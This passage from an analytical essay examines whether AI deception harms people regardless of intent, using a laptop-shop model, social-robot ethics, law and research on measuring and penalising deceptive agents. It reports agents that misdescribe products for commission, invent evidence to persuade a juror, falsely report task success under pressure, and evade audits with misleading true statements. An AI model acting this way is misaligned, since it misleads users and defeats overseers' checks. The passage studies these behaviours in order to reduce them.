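where β measures how readily agents pass it on, δ how readily they correct it, and ρ(A) how strongly the network feeds messages back to agents that have already sent some. If every agent reads three others, ρ(A) is 3, so a falsehood can grow even when agents correct it twice as readily as they pass it on. In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is 0. A falsehood can travel to the end of such a chain, but it can't return as apparent confirmation.

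Researchers had set up the hostile agents in the scheduling task to deceive the others. The planted financial figures were errors, and dropping doubts from a summary is also an error as long as no agent gains from it. An agent could gain from it if people's approval became the reward for summarising. Ghafouri and Ferrara had people read either an original text or the version that remained after agents had relayed it 100 times. Readers found the relayed versions more credible and more polished, although they remembered fewer facts from them. A summarising agent trained on such ratings could learn to leave out doubts because readers trust a text more without them. The experiments with chains didn't test this, since none trained agents on readers' reactions.

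## Why people are harmed whether or not deception was intended

Three shops each describe a quarter of their bad laptops as good. In the first, a clerk lies to earn commission. The second uses the selling agent trained on commission. The third uses an honest agent that relies on a faulty testing device. For every hundred laptops on offer, each shop sells ten bad ones as good, and each of those ten buyers loses 20.

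A buyer's loss depends on what was true, what the seller told them and what they did. The average loss per laptop on offer is

$$L = \sum_{s,m} P(s)\,P(m \mid s)\,\big[u^*(s) - u(a(m), s)\big]$$

where s is the laptop's condition, m the description, a(m) what the buyer does after reading it, u the buyer's result, and u*(s) the best result open to a buyer who knew the condition. The seller enters the formula only through P(m | s), which is how often it gives each description to each kind of laptop. At q = 0.25, every term is zero except the one for bad laptops described as good, so the loss is 0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = 2.0. All three shops have the same rates, so their buyers lose the same amount.

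The argument covers only the direct loss and assumes that buyers respond to all three sellers in the same way. Buyers who suspected the clerk of lying might keep their money, but their suspicion would have the same effect even if the clerk were honest. Intent could still help predict which false description a seller would try next.

### Mistakes that favour the seller

People put up with mistakes from every source of information, but even when the mistakes are unintended, it matters a good deal whether they are random or tend to mislead people in the same direction.

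A careless agent that gave the wrong description of one laptop in ten, whatever the laptop's condition, would write as many false descriptions as the selling agent does at q = 0.25.

| Descriptions | False | Buyer's result per laptop on offer | Cost to the buyer | Sales per laptop on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 0% | 6.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Biased (q = 0.25) | 10% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| Random mistakes | 10% | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.58 |
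| Random mistakes, corrected for good laptops only | 4% | 5.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The random mistakes cost buyers less because six in ten of them are about good laptops, where the buyer only misses a gain of 10. This difference depends on the invented payoffs. If a good laptop were worth 20 to buyers, both kinds of falsehood would cost them 2.0.

The seller's incentive is more important. Correcting the random mistakes would raise sales from 0.58 to 0.60, so the shop earns a little by finding them. Correcting the bias would lower sales from 0.70 to 0.60. The shop therefore has a financial reason to fix the first problem and leave the second alone. (This holds because most of the stock is good. In a shop where 60% of the laptops were bad, random mistakes would raise sales from 0.40 to 0.42, and the shop would have no such reason to correct them.)

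The last row of the table shows how ordinary mistakes can turn into bias. The shop gains 0.06 per laptop on offer by correcting its mistakes about good laptops, and loses 0.04 by correcting those about bad ones. If the staff recheck every laptop that fails to sell and none that sell, the remaining false descriptions will all favour the shop, even though nobody wrote a false one on purpose. Complaints counteract this bias, because people who bought a bad laptop eventually find out, while those who passed up a good one never do.

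The testing device's fault is accidental, but all its mistakes favour the seller too. Repairing it would cost the shop the same 0.10 in sales as correcting the biased agent. So buyers can't rely on the shop to remove a falsehood, even when its cause is innocent.

### Losses beyond the bad purchase

Someone who has bought a bad laptop may stop believing any shop's descriptions. At an honest shop, that person misses out on an average gain of 6 per laptop on offer, three times what a buyer loses by continuing to follow the biased descriptions. The honest shop also loses 0.6 of a sale, and neither loss appears in the accounts of the shop that caused it. In their 2023 survey, *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues worry about the same effect across society, writing that debates over definitions will be little comfort if AI systems undermine trust and spread false beliefs.

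How much harm an agent does also depends on what we compare it with. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. The selling agent leaves buyers 2.0 worse off per laptop on offer than a truthful agent would, but 4 better off than they would be with no agent, because without descriptions they would buy nothing. The shop could therefore correctly say that its agent makes customers better off on average. The ten who end up with a bad laptop are 20 worse off under either comparison.

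For the shop, the truthful agent seems the fairer comparison. The shop already had the test results and would have lost only sales by passing them on. Choosing a comparison is harder for a chatbot that someone has talked to for a year. Carroll and colleagues point out that we can't just compare people with how they were before, because people change anyway and many changes are good, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. We would have to estimate what the person would have come to believe without the chatbot.

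A false description can take a decision away from someone even when it costs them no money. The desk worker is happy with her weak battery, but she would have chosen differently if the agent had described it accurately. Carroll and colleagues call an influence *covert* to the degree that a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer. People can't consent to such an influence, and they may fail to resist it.

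Influence that an agent has learned may also be covert because, as Carroll and colleagues note, even the system's designers may not understand the strategies it uses. A clerk who lies knows what he is doing, and a colleague might report him. In the second shop, there may be nobody who knows that the word "good" has changed its meaning, and so nobody who can warn the buyers.

The usual ways of spotting a liar also don't work well. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher describes how a robot's human features automatically trigger human expectations, which the robot can easily violate because it has abilities that people lack. His example, from earlier work on robots and privacy, is a robot that looks away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. Averted eyes are good evidence that a person isn't looking, but they don't show whether this robot is recording, so someone who relies on them is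 less able to protect their privacy.

Something similar probably applies to written descriptions, although this is an analogy and not a finding. Buyers who distrust a clerk may watch for hesitation or a changing story, but an agent can write "good" as fluently about a bad laptop as about a good one. Buyers may also consider what the seller has to gain and conclude that a computer program has no reason to lie. Even if they are right about the agent's intentions, that conclusion could lead them to buy a bad laptop.

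### Robots that seem to care

The closest study of whether deception needs a deceiver comes from the ethics of social robots, which are robots built to interact with people. One example is Paro, a furry robot seal designed for therapy with older people. Its makers wanted it to remind people of a pet and relieve their stress. They did not try to convince anyone that it was alive, so some philosophers see no deception in it.

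Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, disagree. They argue that we should focus on the person who acquires the false belief, and they give examples where nobody planned to deceive. Some care homes give people with dementia ordinary baby dolls, designed for children, to bring back memories of parenthood. Many of these people come to believe that the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some would give up their own bed so that it can sleep well. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that if the dolls can deceive, so can a robot whose owner believes it loves them, even if its makers only meant to entertain.

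This idea is broader than functional deception, under which the doll's effect would count as an error. A robot's displays of affection would be functional deception if they stayed in the product because they made people buy more robots, whether or not anyone at the company had thought of it that way.

Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its likely impact on individuals and society. They fear that children or lonely older people may come to prefer a robot that always agrees with them, or confide in it without knowing who else will receive what they say. Relatives may visit less because the robot seems to provide company. People may also overestimate what a robot understands and trust it with decisions it can't make. For example, a robot that looks after children would have to distinguish between a child picking up scissors for a craft project and one about to poke them into a toaster.

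Their evidence for the worst harms is indirect, as they acknowledge, because it would be unethical to leave babies with robots as an experiment. They cite children in Romanian orphanages and infant monkeys raised with wire or cloth dummies. Those cases are good evidence of what happens to the young without a caring adult, but much weaker evidence of what happens to a child who has a robot as well as parents.

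Danaher also doesn't require the robot to have human-like intentions, but he reaches a different verdict on robots that seem to care. He divides robot deception into three kinds by what the misleading signal is about:

- In *external state deception*, it is about the world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell a treatment.
- In *superficial state deception*, it suggests an ability or feeling that the robot lacks.
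- In *hidden state deception*, it conceals an ability that the robot has, such as the hidden camera.

A robot seller that calls a bad laptop good is engaging in deception of the first kind. Danaher considers this important in practice but philosophically unremarkable, because the rules that apply to a human seller should also apply to a robot.

He argues that the second kind is usually no deception at all. We can't inspect each other's feelings, so we judge whether a friend's affection is real by how the friend behaves. If a robot behaves affectionately in a rich and consistent way, he thinks we should accept its affection on the same evidence. He claims only that behavior is the best evidence we have of feelings, not that feelings are nothing more than behavior. He doesn't think a missing brain would settle the matter, since some people lack much of the usual brain tissue because of a medical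 condition and we don't doubt their feelings.

This argument seems weaker for an agent trained on human approval. If displays of affection earned high ratings, we should expect the agent to produce them whether or not it feels any affection, so they are poor evidence that it does. Danaher allows for doubt when a robot's behavior is inconsistent. Williams and colleagues' chatbot would fail his test, since it acted as a supportive listener while encouraging vulnerable users to take drugs.

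Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind because it can be a form of betrayal. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as a friendship, which rest on shared history and a sense of belonging. Thick relations carry duties of loyalty. Danaher thinks a companion robot can have a thick relation with its owner, especially if its makers sell it as a friend, and that it betrays the owner if it secretly works against their interests. A false statement about the outside world can also be a betrayal, for example if the robot keeps giving bad advice.

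On this view, it matters who calls the laptop good. A shop's agent has little relationship with its buyers, but a companion chatbot that had comforted someone through a bereavement and then recommended the same bad laptop for the same commission would also betray a friend. The buyer loses 20 either way, so the betrayal is a second wrong that doesn't increase the direct loss. The friendship may also make such losses more common, because people are more likely to follow a friend's advice.

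### Harm, wrongness and blame

Sharkey and Sharkey are answering Sorell and Draper, who hold that deception requires someone to create a false belief intentionally. Sorell and Draper think deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver wants to manipulate people for the deceiver's own ends. This view is partly right, because the lying clerk deserves more blame than the owner of a faulty testing device, although their customers lose the same amount. An act can also be wrong without causing harm. Suppose the clerk believes that a laptop is bad and calls it good, but it turns out to be good. The buyer is better off by 10, but the clerk has still treated the buyer badly.

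But the losses are equal whether or not the blame is. Someone can accept everything Sorell and Draper say about wrongness and still want the selling agent corrected as urgently as the clerk. Their view makes it harder to decide who should answer for what happened in the second shop, since on their view there was no deceiver there and therefore no wrong.

Sharkey and Sharkey reject the suggestion that the robot is responsible. They hold this view even of the evolved robots of Floreano and colleagues, because people chose those robots' surroundings and programmed the score they evolved to raise. They are also reluctant to blame users, who may have little choice about treating a needy-looking robot as alive. They place some responsibility on the people who design, program and sell the robot, if those people should have foreseen a harmful deception. A toy maker who intends only to amuse can still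 foresee that children will take a robot pet for a living one.

Other researchers assign responsibility in much the same way. Kenton and colleagues attribute unintended bad behavior in language agents to a designer's mistake in specifying the task, and they recall an old management phrase about rewarding one thing while hoping for another. The shop did this when it rewarded the agent for sales while hoping for honest descriptions. Carroll and colleagues say that talk of a system's intent should never excuse its designers. They also report the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator needs only an aim and a reckless attitude to how they achieve it, which comes close to describing the selling agent.

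The shop's blame can also change over time, because it depends on what the shop can foresee. When the shop first switches to commission, it may not know that q will rise, though by now it could find out from published research. Suppose the shop then learns from an audit that q is 0.25 and changes nothing. The agent is no more or less guilty than before, but the shop is now knowingly selling bad laptops.

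Some false beliefs are harmless and even welcome. An audience at a robot show can enjoy the illusion that a machine is alive while trying to work out the trick. Sharkey and Sharkey accept such entertainment and cite evidence that robot pets like Paro can improve vulnerable people's wellbeing. An article on the site Technology and Society adds the example of a rescue robot that calms someone who is panicking. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, by contrast, argues that an imaginary relationship with a robot is wrong in itself, because we have a duty to see the world as it is. Such a strict duty is hard to apply to someone with dementia whose distress the robot relieves.

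Judging by impact is weak because somebody has to predict the impact, and that is often the party that profits. The shop will readily believe that a small lie about a battery does the desk worker no harm. Consent is a better test when people can give it. Unlike the audience at the show, the desk worker hasn't agreed to an illusion. For people who can't consent, Sharkey and Sharkey would put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, as with medicines. Sensitive uses, such as care for small children, could be illegal until the manufacturer had shown convincing evidence of benefit.

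Training on approval makes it harder to separate falsehoods that people welcome from those they don't. A real traveller would have been happy with a false confirmation from Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot until the day of the flight. If the reward is given when the conversation ends, it is the same for this falsehood as for a harmless one.

### What the law requires

A buyer who sues the shop has to prove something about the seller as well as the loss. Legal rules differ in how much they depend on what the seller knew or intended.

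| Rule | What it requires of the seller | What effect it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tort of deceit | Knowledge that the statement was false, or recklessness | The buyer relied on it and lost by it |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Lack of reasonable care | The buyer reasonably relied on it and lost by it |
| US deception standard | No knowledge or intent | It was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters |
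| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Unclear: the text contains both "purposefully" and "effect" | Distorted behavior and actual or likely significant harm |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No fault, but the product must be defective | Injury, or damage to property or data |

*Deceit*, the traditional claim against a swindler in English law and the systems descended from it, fits the first shop well. The buyer has to prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false, didn't believe it, or didn't care whether it was true. The House of Lords set this rule in Derry v Peek in 1889. The directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power, honestly but mistakenly believing that it would get the necessary consent. The court held that they were not liable for deceit, even though they had been careless.

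The selling agent isn't a legal person, so a court would ask what people at the shop knew. Before the audit, nobody there knew about the misreports, so a claim in deceit would probably fail. After it, the claim is stronger, though the shop could argue that it knew only how often the agent misdescribed laptops, not which ones. If deceit were the only rule, a shop would be safer training its agent on commission and never checking the results than writing the same false descriptions itself. Deceit also covers reckless statements, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because a shop can sincerely trust its agent on very thin evidence.

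A seller can be liable for *negligent misrepresentation* without intending to deceive, if it failed to take reasonable care. A Canadian case applied this rule to a chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days, but linked to a page on the same website stating that the reduced fare was not available after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within a week, but didn't get the reduced fare.

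*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, over a misleading statement by the airline's chatbot. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that relying on it was reasonable, and that this caused a loss, but not that the chatbot intended to mislead. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

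The decision is a weak precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) expected many similar cases but called this a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The reasoning on damages illustrates that superficiality. The Civil Resolution Tribunal said it would put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the false statement, and accepted that Moffatt would not then have flown at short notice. But it awarded the difference between the full and the reduced fare, which is closer to treating the chatbot's promise as true. For the buyer of a bad laptop, who loses 20 and would have gained 10 if the description had been true, damages are 20 if they undo the effect of the false description and 30 if they treat it as true.

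Negligence doesn't cover falsehoods that occur despite reasonable care. Air Canada offered no account of how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal never had to decide how much testing is enough. A better-prepared shop might show that it checked its agent after 2,000 laptops and found, correctly at the time, that it misdescribed only 4% of the bad ones. Most people also won't do what Moffatt did and pursue a small loss for fifteen months. If the shop earns 1 on each sale and pays 20 to every misled buyer who sues, misreporting loses money only if more than one in twenty misled buyers sue. Even then, the payments don't reduce the agent's reward, so the agent keeps misreporting until someone changes what it learns from.

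In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without waiting for a buyer to sue. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product. This test does not consider the seller's intent, and all three shops would probably meet it.

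The standard also covers omissions, such as the missing battery warning. If a practice affects or mainly targets a particular group, the FTC judges reasonableness from that group's perspective. An effect on the group is enough, so the standard could apply to an agent that has learned to mislead only the most trusting 2% of buyers, even though nobody chose to target them. The main gap is that buyers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, so a small shop's customers depend on the agency taking up their case or on their own state's laws.

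The European Union's AI Act goes further and bans some deceptive systems. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy, covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

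The law firm Arthur Cox concludes from the word "effect" that the ban doesn't require intention. That is the natural reading of the second half of the sentence, but the first half contains the word "purposefully". A company could argue that a technique its agent happened to learn during training wasn't purposeful because nobody intended it. If that argument succeeded, the word "effect" would rarely matter in cases of learned deception, which is a reason to think the argument should fail.

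The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices two days after the ban took effect. One example is a general-purpose chatbot that may use deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm. Before releasing it, the provider has to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against reasonably foreseeable harm. The foreseeability condition resembles Sharkey and Sharkey's test of what the makers should have foreseen. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that the guidelines aren't binding.

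For the laptop shop, the requirement of significant harm is probably the bigger obstacle to applying the ban, which seems meant for worse than the sale of one bad laptop. The guidelines say that consumer law still applies in full, and that providers may still be liable for harm under other EU or national laws. A shop that doesn't violate Article 5 can therefore still break the rules against misleading customers.

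The liability laws that the guidelines mention include the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or dishonest. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

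The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property other than the defective product itself, and the loss of data that isn't for professional use. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone who paid too much for a bad laptop can't claim for it. It is a better fit for the case in Guo and colleagues' study, where an agent found no dose for a blood thinner and gave its user one anyway. A patient who took that dose and had a haemorrhage would have suffered damage that the directive recognises, but would still have to convince a court that the false answer was a defect in the software. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so the courts will have to decide whether an agent's invented answer counts as information or as part of the product.

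## Measuring and reducing deception without settling intent

Buyers at the three shops lost the same amount, whether the seller was lying, trained on commission or relying on a faulty device. To reduce that loss, one can therefore start by measuring false descriptions and their effects, without first deciding what the seller intended. At least two methods now do this with language models, and both depend on knowing the truth.

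### Comparing a listener's beliefs with the truth

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, had pairs of language models talk to each other in four tasks. In one, a seller who knows the facts about a house tries to persuade a buyer to come and see it. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

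where φ lists the facts as ones (true) and zeros (false), b_0 is what the listener believes at the start, and b_n is what the listener believes after the speaker's n-th and last message. The double bars mean that we add up the distances for all the facts. M is positive if the conversation took the listener further from the truth.

When q is 0.25, a buyer who reads "good" about a bad laptop raises their probability that it is good from 0.6 to 0.857. The true value is 0, so M is 0.257. Three true sentences about the screen would give the same score if they had the same effect on the buyer's belief. If the agent leaves out a fact and the buyer's belief about it doesn't change, M is 0, so the measure can miss omissions. Averages can also hide deception. Over all the shop's laptops, M averages about −0.31 because most of the descriptions are true.

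A separate language model estimates the listener's beliefs from the conversation and the listener's private information. To test the measure, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. The ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with a measure of how far beliefs moved in any direction, and 0.61 with a count of false statements. With only 60 conversations, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 could easily be chance. The listeners were language models too, so the ratings don't show that the estimates would be right for human listeners.

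The measure doesn't depend on whether the speaker benefited, so it also counts errors. The shop with the faulty device would get the same score as the one with the trained agent, and telling them apart would require a further test, such as changing the commission.

Because M uses absolute distances, an agent that learned to minimise it would also do better by sounding certain when it is unsure. Suppose a battery has a 70% chance of lasting a year. A buyer who believes exactly that is off by 0.3 if it lasts and 0.7 if it doesn't, or 0.42 on average. A buyer who is certain it will last is off by only 0.3 on average. Squared distances would solve this, since the first buyer's average would be 0.21 and the second's would still be 0.3. The problem doesn't arise in the house task, where the seller knows every fact.

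Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house task, rewarding it for low misalignment. They rescaled M to run from 0 to 1, so the values below can be used to compare models but aren't percentages.

| Version of the model | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
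| Trained by reinforcement learning against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is the 77.6% reduction reported in the abstract. Abdulhai and colleagues write that it did not significantly reduce performance, but success at the task was about a quarter lower. Imitating filtered conversations halved the misalignment with almost no loss in task success, so it may be the better choice for a company that needs the agent to sell.

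The same kind of estimate served as both the reward and the final test, so the model may have learned partly to score well on that estimate without improving. New human ratings of the trained model's conversations would show how much of the improvement is real.

### Giving the agent the facts

An agent that reports something false may not have known it was false. *DecepEval* deals with this by giving agents the relevant facts and an honest way to finish, such as pausing the task or asking for a review. If a tool responds that a file doesn't exist and the agent reports a successful download, missing information can't explain the false report.

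Each of the 1,532 pairs of tasks has one version with an inducement to misrepresent the facts and a neutral version with the same facts, tools and materials. The inducement may be pressure (such as the threat of replacement for missing a deadline), an incentive, an opportunity (such as a form whose contents nobody checks), or a conflict between goals. Nine models attempted the tasks, and another language model judged whether they had misrepresented the facts. The judge's verdicts matched those of human volunteers in 97 of 100 cases.

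| Type of task | Average deception rate, neutral | Average with inducement | Range with inducement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% | 27–81% |
| Coding | 10% | 37% | 11–68% |
| Long tasks with changing information | 31% | 87% | 48–100% |

In the long tasks, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3% to almost 100%, so a low rate under ordinary conditions is weak evidence about how an agent will behave when honesty puts it at a disadvantage.

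The distinction between deception and inability is least convincing for the long tasks. An agent may lose track of a fact it received early on, which might explain part of the 31%. Some inducements also come close to instructions, for example when a department requires the agent to keep a review's original conclusion without reopening the review.

More inducements didn't always produce more deception. Claude Opus 5's deception rate was 59% with an incentive alone but 19% when the researchers combined all four kinds of inducement, and it refused more than twice as often under the combination. The obvious manipulation may have made it more cautious. A company that tests its agent only with crude pressure could get a reassuring result that wouldn't hold in ordinary work.

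The benchmark defines deception as "goal-directed", but its judge only compares the agent's statements and actions with the facts. Nobody in the tasks acts on the agent's reports, so the rates don't show whether anyone would believe the reports or whether the agent would benefit.

Both methods need ground truth, meaning a reliable record of the facts. Researchers can write the facts themselves when they invent a house or a missing file. The laptop shop has its test results, but if the testing device is faulty, comparing descriptions with those results won't show whether the descriptions are accurate. And when a chatbot calls a business plan promising, it may take years to find out whether it was right.

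### Changing what a false description earns

One remedy is to remove the conflict of interest by sharing rewards. In the robot experiments, useful signals evolved when the robots were identical or when whole colonies were selected together. The shop could similarly add a share w of the buyer's gain or loss to the agent's commission. Selling a bad laptop as good would then earn the agent 1 − 20w, which is negative if w is above 0.05.

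This requires the shop to know how the purchase turned out for the buyer, which a rating at the time of purchase wouldn't show. Sharing a reward also protects only those who share it. If several selling agents shared their commissions, they would have less reason to mislead each other but just as much reason to mislead buyers.

Refunds are easier to arrange. Suppose a share r of the people who bought a bad laptop return it, and the agent loses its commission on those sales. A false description still earns 1 − r on average, while calling the laptop bad earns 0. So cancelled commissions slow the rise in q but can't reverse it, because that would require a false description to earn less than an honest one.

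A fine can achieve this. Suppose the shop retests a random share a of the laptops that the agent called good, and subtracts a fine F from the agent's reward for each bad one it finds. If we measure F in commissions, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 0.4\,(1 - aF)\,q(1-q)$$

Misreporting is unprofitable when aF is greater than 1. If the shop audits 5% of these laptops, the fine has to be worth more than 20 sales. With a fine worth 30 sales, the gradient is −0.2q(1 − q), so training lowers q instead of raising it.

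| How the shop pays the agent | Average reward for calling a bad laptop good | Misreporting loses money when |
|---|---|---|
| Commission only | 1 | never |
| No commission on returned laptops | 1 − r | never |
| Commission plus a share of the buyer's result | 1 − 20w | w > 0.05 |
| Commission minus fines | 1 − aF | aF > 1 |

This calculation assumes that the retest finds every bad laptop it examines. If it finds only four in five, the fine has to exceed 25 commissions. The calculation also holds only on average, and rare fines give a noisy training signal. At q = 0.01, the agent earns a false commission about once every 250 laptops, but with 5% audits it pays a fine only about once every 5,000. Its misreport rate may rise for a while before the first fine. During training, however, the shop already has a test result for every laptop, so it can check every description. This makes a = 1, and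 any fine above one commission is enough.

### How well penalties work

The closest experimental test of fines is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small language model plays the prosecutor and tries to convince a juror, played by a larger model, that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor gets three messages and a fixed list of evidence. A judge model can then identify claims that aren't on the list. The prosecutor's reward is the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

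Without penalties, 100 steps of training against a sceptical juror raised the number of invented claims from about one per game to more than six. This is a much larger effect than El and Zou found in sales pitches, although here the reward was the juror's belief rather than a sale.

Some of the invented claims were probably mistakes. When Wei and colleagues later asked the models about them, the models accepted some as true, and did so more often as training went on. So the researchers trained models to recognise their own fabrications as well. The models became almost perfect at this, but kept using misaligned strategies, such as inventing evidence or pressuring the juror, about as often as before.

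Defining the forbidden strategies in the prompt reduced their number by 6% for one model and 14% for the other. Having the models imitate examples without these strategies reduced it further, by up to 45%. But once training rewarded only persuasion, the models soon went back to the forbidden strategies, even when their written reasoning showed that they could identify them.

Penalties worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy that the judge found in a game. This did not require anyone to decide which inventions were deliberate. After 200 steps, the number of such strategies had fallen by 55–57%, or by 60–72% in models that had first imitated clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini.

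But the models also improved less at persuading. Those trained without the clean examples became 26–27% more persuasive, whereas the same two models had become 76% and 132% more persuasive when trained without penalties on a simpler prompt. Some of that reduction was intended, since part of the earlier gain presumably came from invented claims.

Pressure on the juror decreased more than false or distorted claims did, perhaps partly because of how the penalty was designed. A model loses 0.3 for inventing evidence in a game, whether it invents one item or six, so inventing more after the first item adds no penalty. It also still gains overall if an invention raises the juror's probability by more than 0.3. Wei and colleagues didn't test a penalty for each false claim, which would be closer to the shop's fine for each bad laptop.

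*DecepEval* offers some indirect evidence that checks reduce deception. With inducements, deception was least frequent in software engineering (37%), where tests can expose a false claim of success, and exceeded 70% in medicine, law and finance. But these fields differ in many other ways, and Claude Opus 5 deceived more often in coding tasks (64%) than when reporting on its use of tools (36%).

### When the check misses something

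An agent trained against a check may learn to mislead in ways the check doesn't cover. Suppose the shop audits 5% of the laptops described as "good", with a fine of 25 for each false description, but never audits descriptions without that word. Calling a bad laptop "good" loses the agent 0.25 on average, but praising the screen without mentioning the battery still earns 1 if the buyer buys. Training would move the agent from false statements to misleading true ones, and the misreport rate measured by the audits would be near zero while the same number of buyers took home bad laptops.

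The 2025 survey *AI Deception* argues more generally that attempts to reduce deception act as a selection pressure and can favour more covert forms. It also claims that deception can't be removed without damaging a model's core intelligence, which seems too strong. In the shop, an honest policy requires a different reward but no less ability than a dishonest one.

We can't tell from Wei and colleagues' results how serious the problem is in practice. The same model played the juror, judged the strategies during training and counted them afterwards. If the prosecutor had learned to mislead in a way that this model overlooks, the count would still have fallen. A second judge not used in training could show whether this happened.

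### Helping buyers judge what they read

Reputation can help buyers even if nobody changes the agent. At q = 0.25, one in seven of the laptops people buy is bad. If every buyer wrote an honest review, the chance that the last 20 reviews were all positive would be less than 5%, so a newcomer would almost certainly find a warning. At q = 0.02, the chance would be 77%. Reviews can therefore expose frequent misreporting fairly quickly, but not misreporting that is rare or that affects only buyers who never notice it.

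Reputation is less certain to improve the agent. The original training rule doesn't count customers who stay away, so reputation could help only if the agent's reward included future sales or the owner reacted to the reviews. In the sustainability game, a record of each agent's truthfulness hardly changed how often agents made false announcements.

Reviews are also easy to fake. Li and colleagues describe a seller whose agents pose as independent bidders and commenters to make an item seem in demand. A shop could give its agent a new name whenever the old one got bad reviews. Limiting reviews to confirmed purchases and linking them to the company would make both tricks harder. Reviews should also state which version of the agent they are about.

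Li and colleagues propose that agents keep an auditable record of their beliefs. They use "belief" to mean only a stored commitment that influences what the agent does next, so the record requires no theory of what a model really thinks. Each entry would record what changed, the evidence for the change and the source. A filter called a Cognitive Firewall would limit or reject changes that rest on weak evidence and seem to exploit a vulnerability.

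Such a record could help the buyer's assistant trace the three web pages calling a laptop good to the shop's description and count them only once. But a claim traced to its source can still be false. An agent might also misstate its own evidence, as many did in Guo and colleagues' tests, so the software around the agent should write the entries directly from the tools' output. Li and colleagues discuss the risk of false alarms and the difficulty of running such a system at scale.

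### Training without an incentive to influence

A fine competes with the agent's reason to influence the buyer, while another approach removes that reason during training. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train an agent in a modified model of its environment, where its actions can't earn reward through a variable it should leave alone. Ward and colleagues planned to apply this method to deception, with the receiver's decision as that variable.

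In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested a way to remove the incentive to deceive in a game between an army and its rival. During training, they stopped the rival's decision from depending on whether the army defended or retreated. A weak army then had nothing to gain from looking strong, so it learned to retreat, which suited it better.

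The laptop shop could do this by training its agent only with buyers who have already paid. As in the test for intention, it would have to add the bonus of 0.1 for accurate descriptions, since otherwise q would not change. The gradient would then be −0.04q(1 − q), a tenth as strong as the push from commission, so it would be best to start with an agent that is already fairly honest. If the shop later resumed training on real sales, the push from commission would return.

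The method also blocks useful influence. In Sahbane and colleagues' second game, the sender knows a number that the receiver has to guess. The sender usually benefits from a correct guess, but one time in ten it would benefit more from a particular wrong one. When training ignored the sender's influence on the guess, the sender had no way to earn reward and learned nothing. An agent trained this way wouldn't learn to teach or advise people either.

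Sahbane and colleagues therefore compared it with *shielding*. Their shield checks each new policy for deception in every possible situation, and accepts the policy only if it finds none. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. But the games have a single step, the receiver never adapts, and there are few enough situations to check them all. Checking every situation would be impossible for an agent that writes free text. The shield also needs an honest policy to start from. It uses Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, so it has to test for intention, which changing the training environment doesn't require.

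### What organisations and users can do

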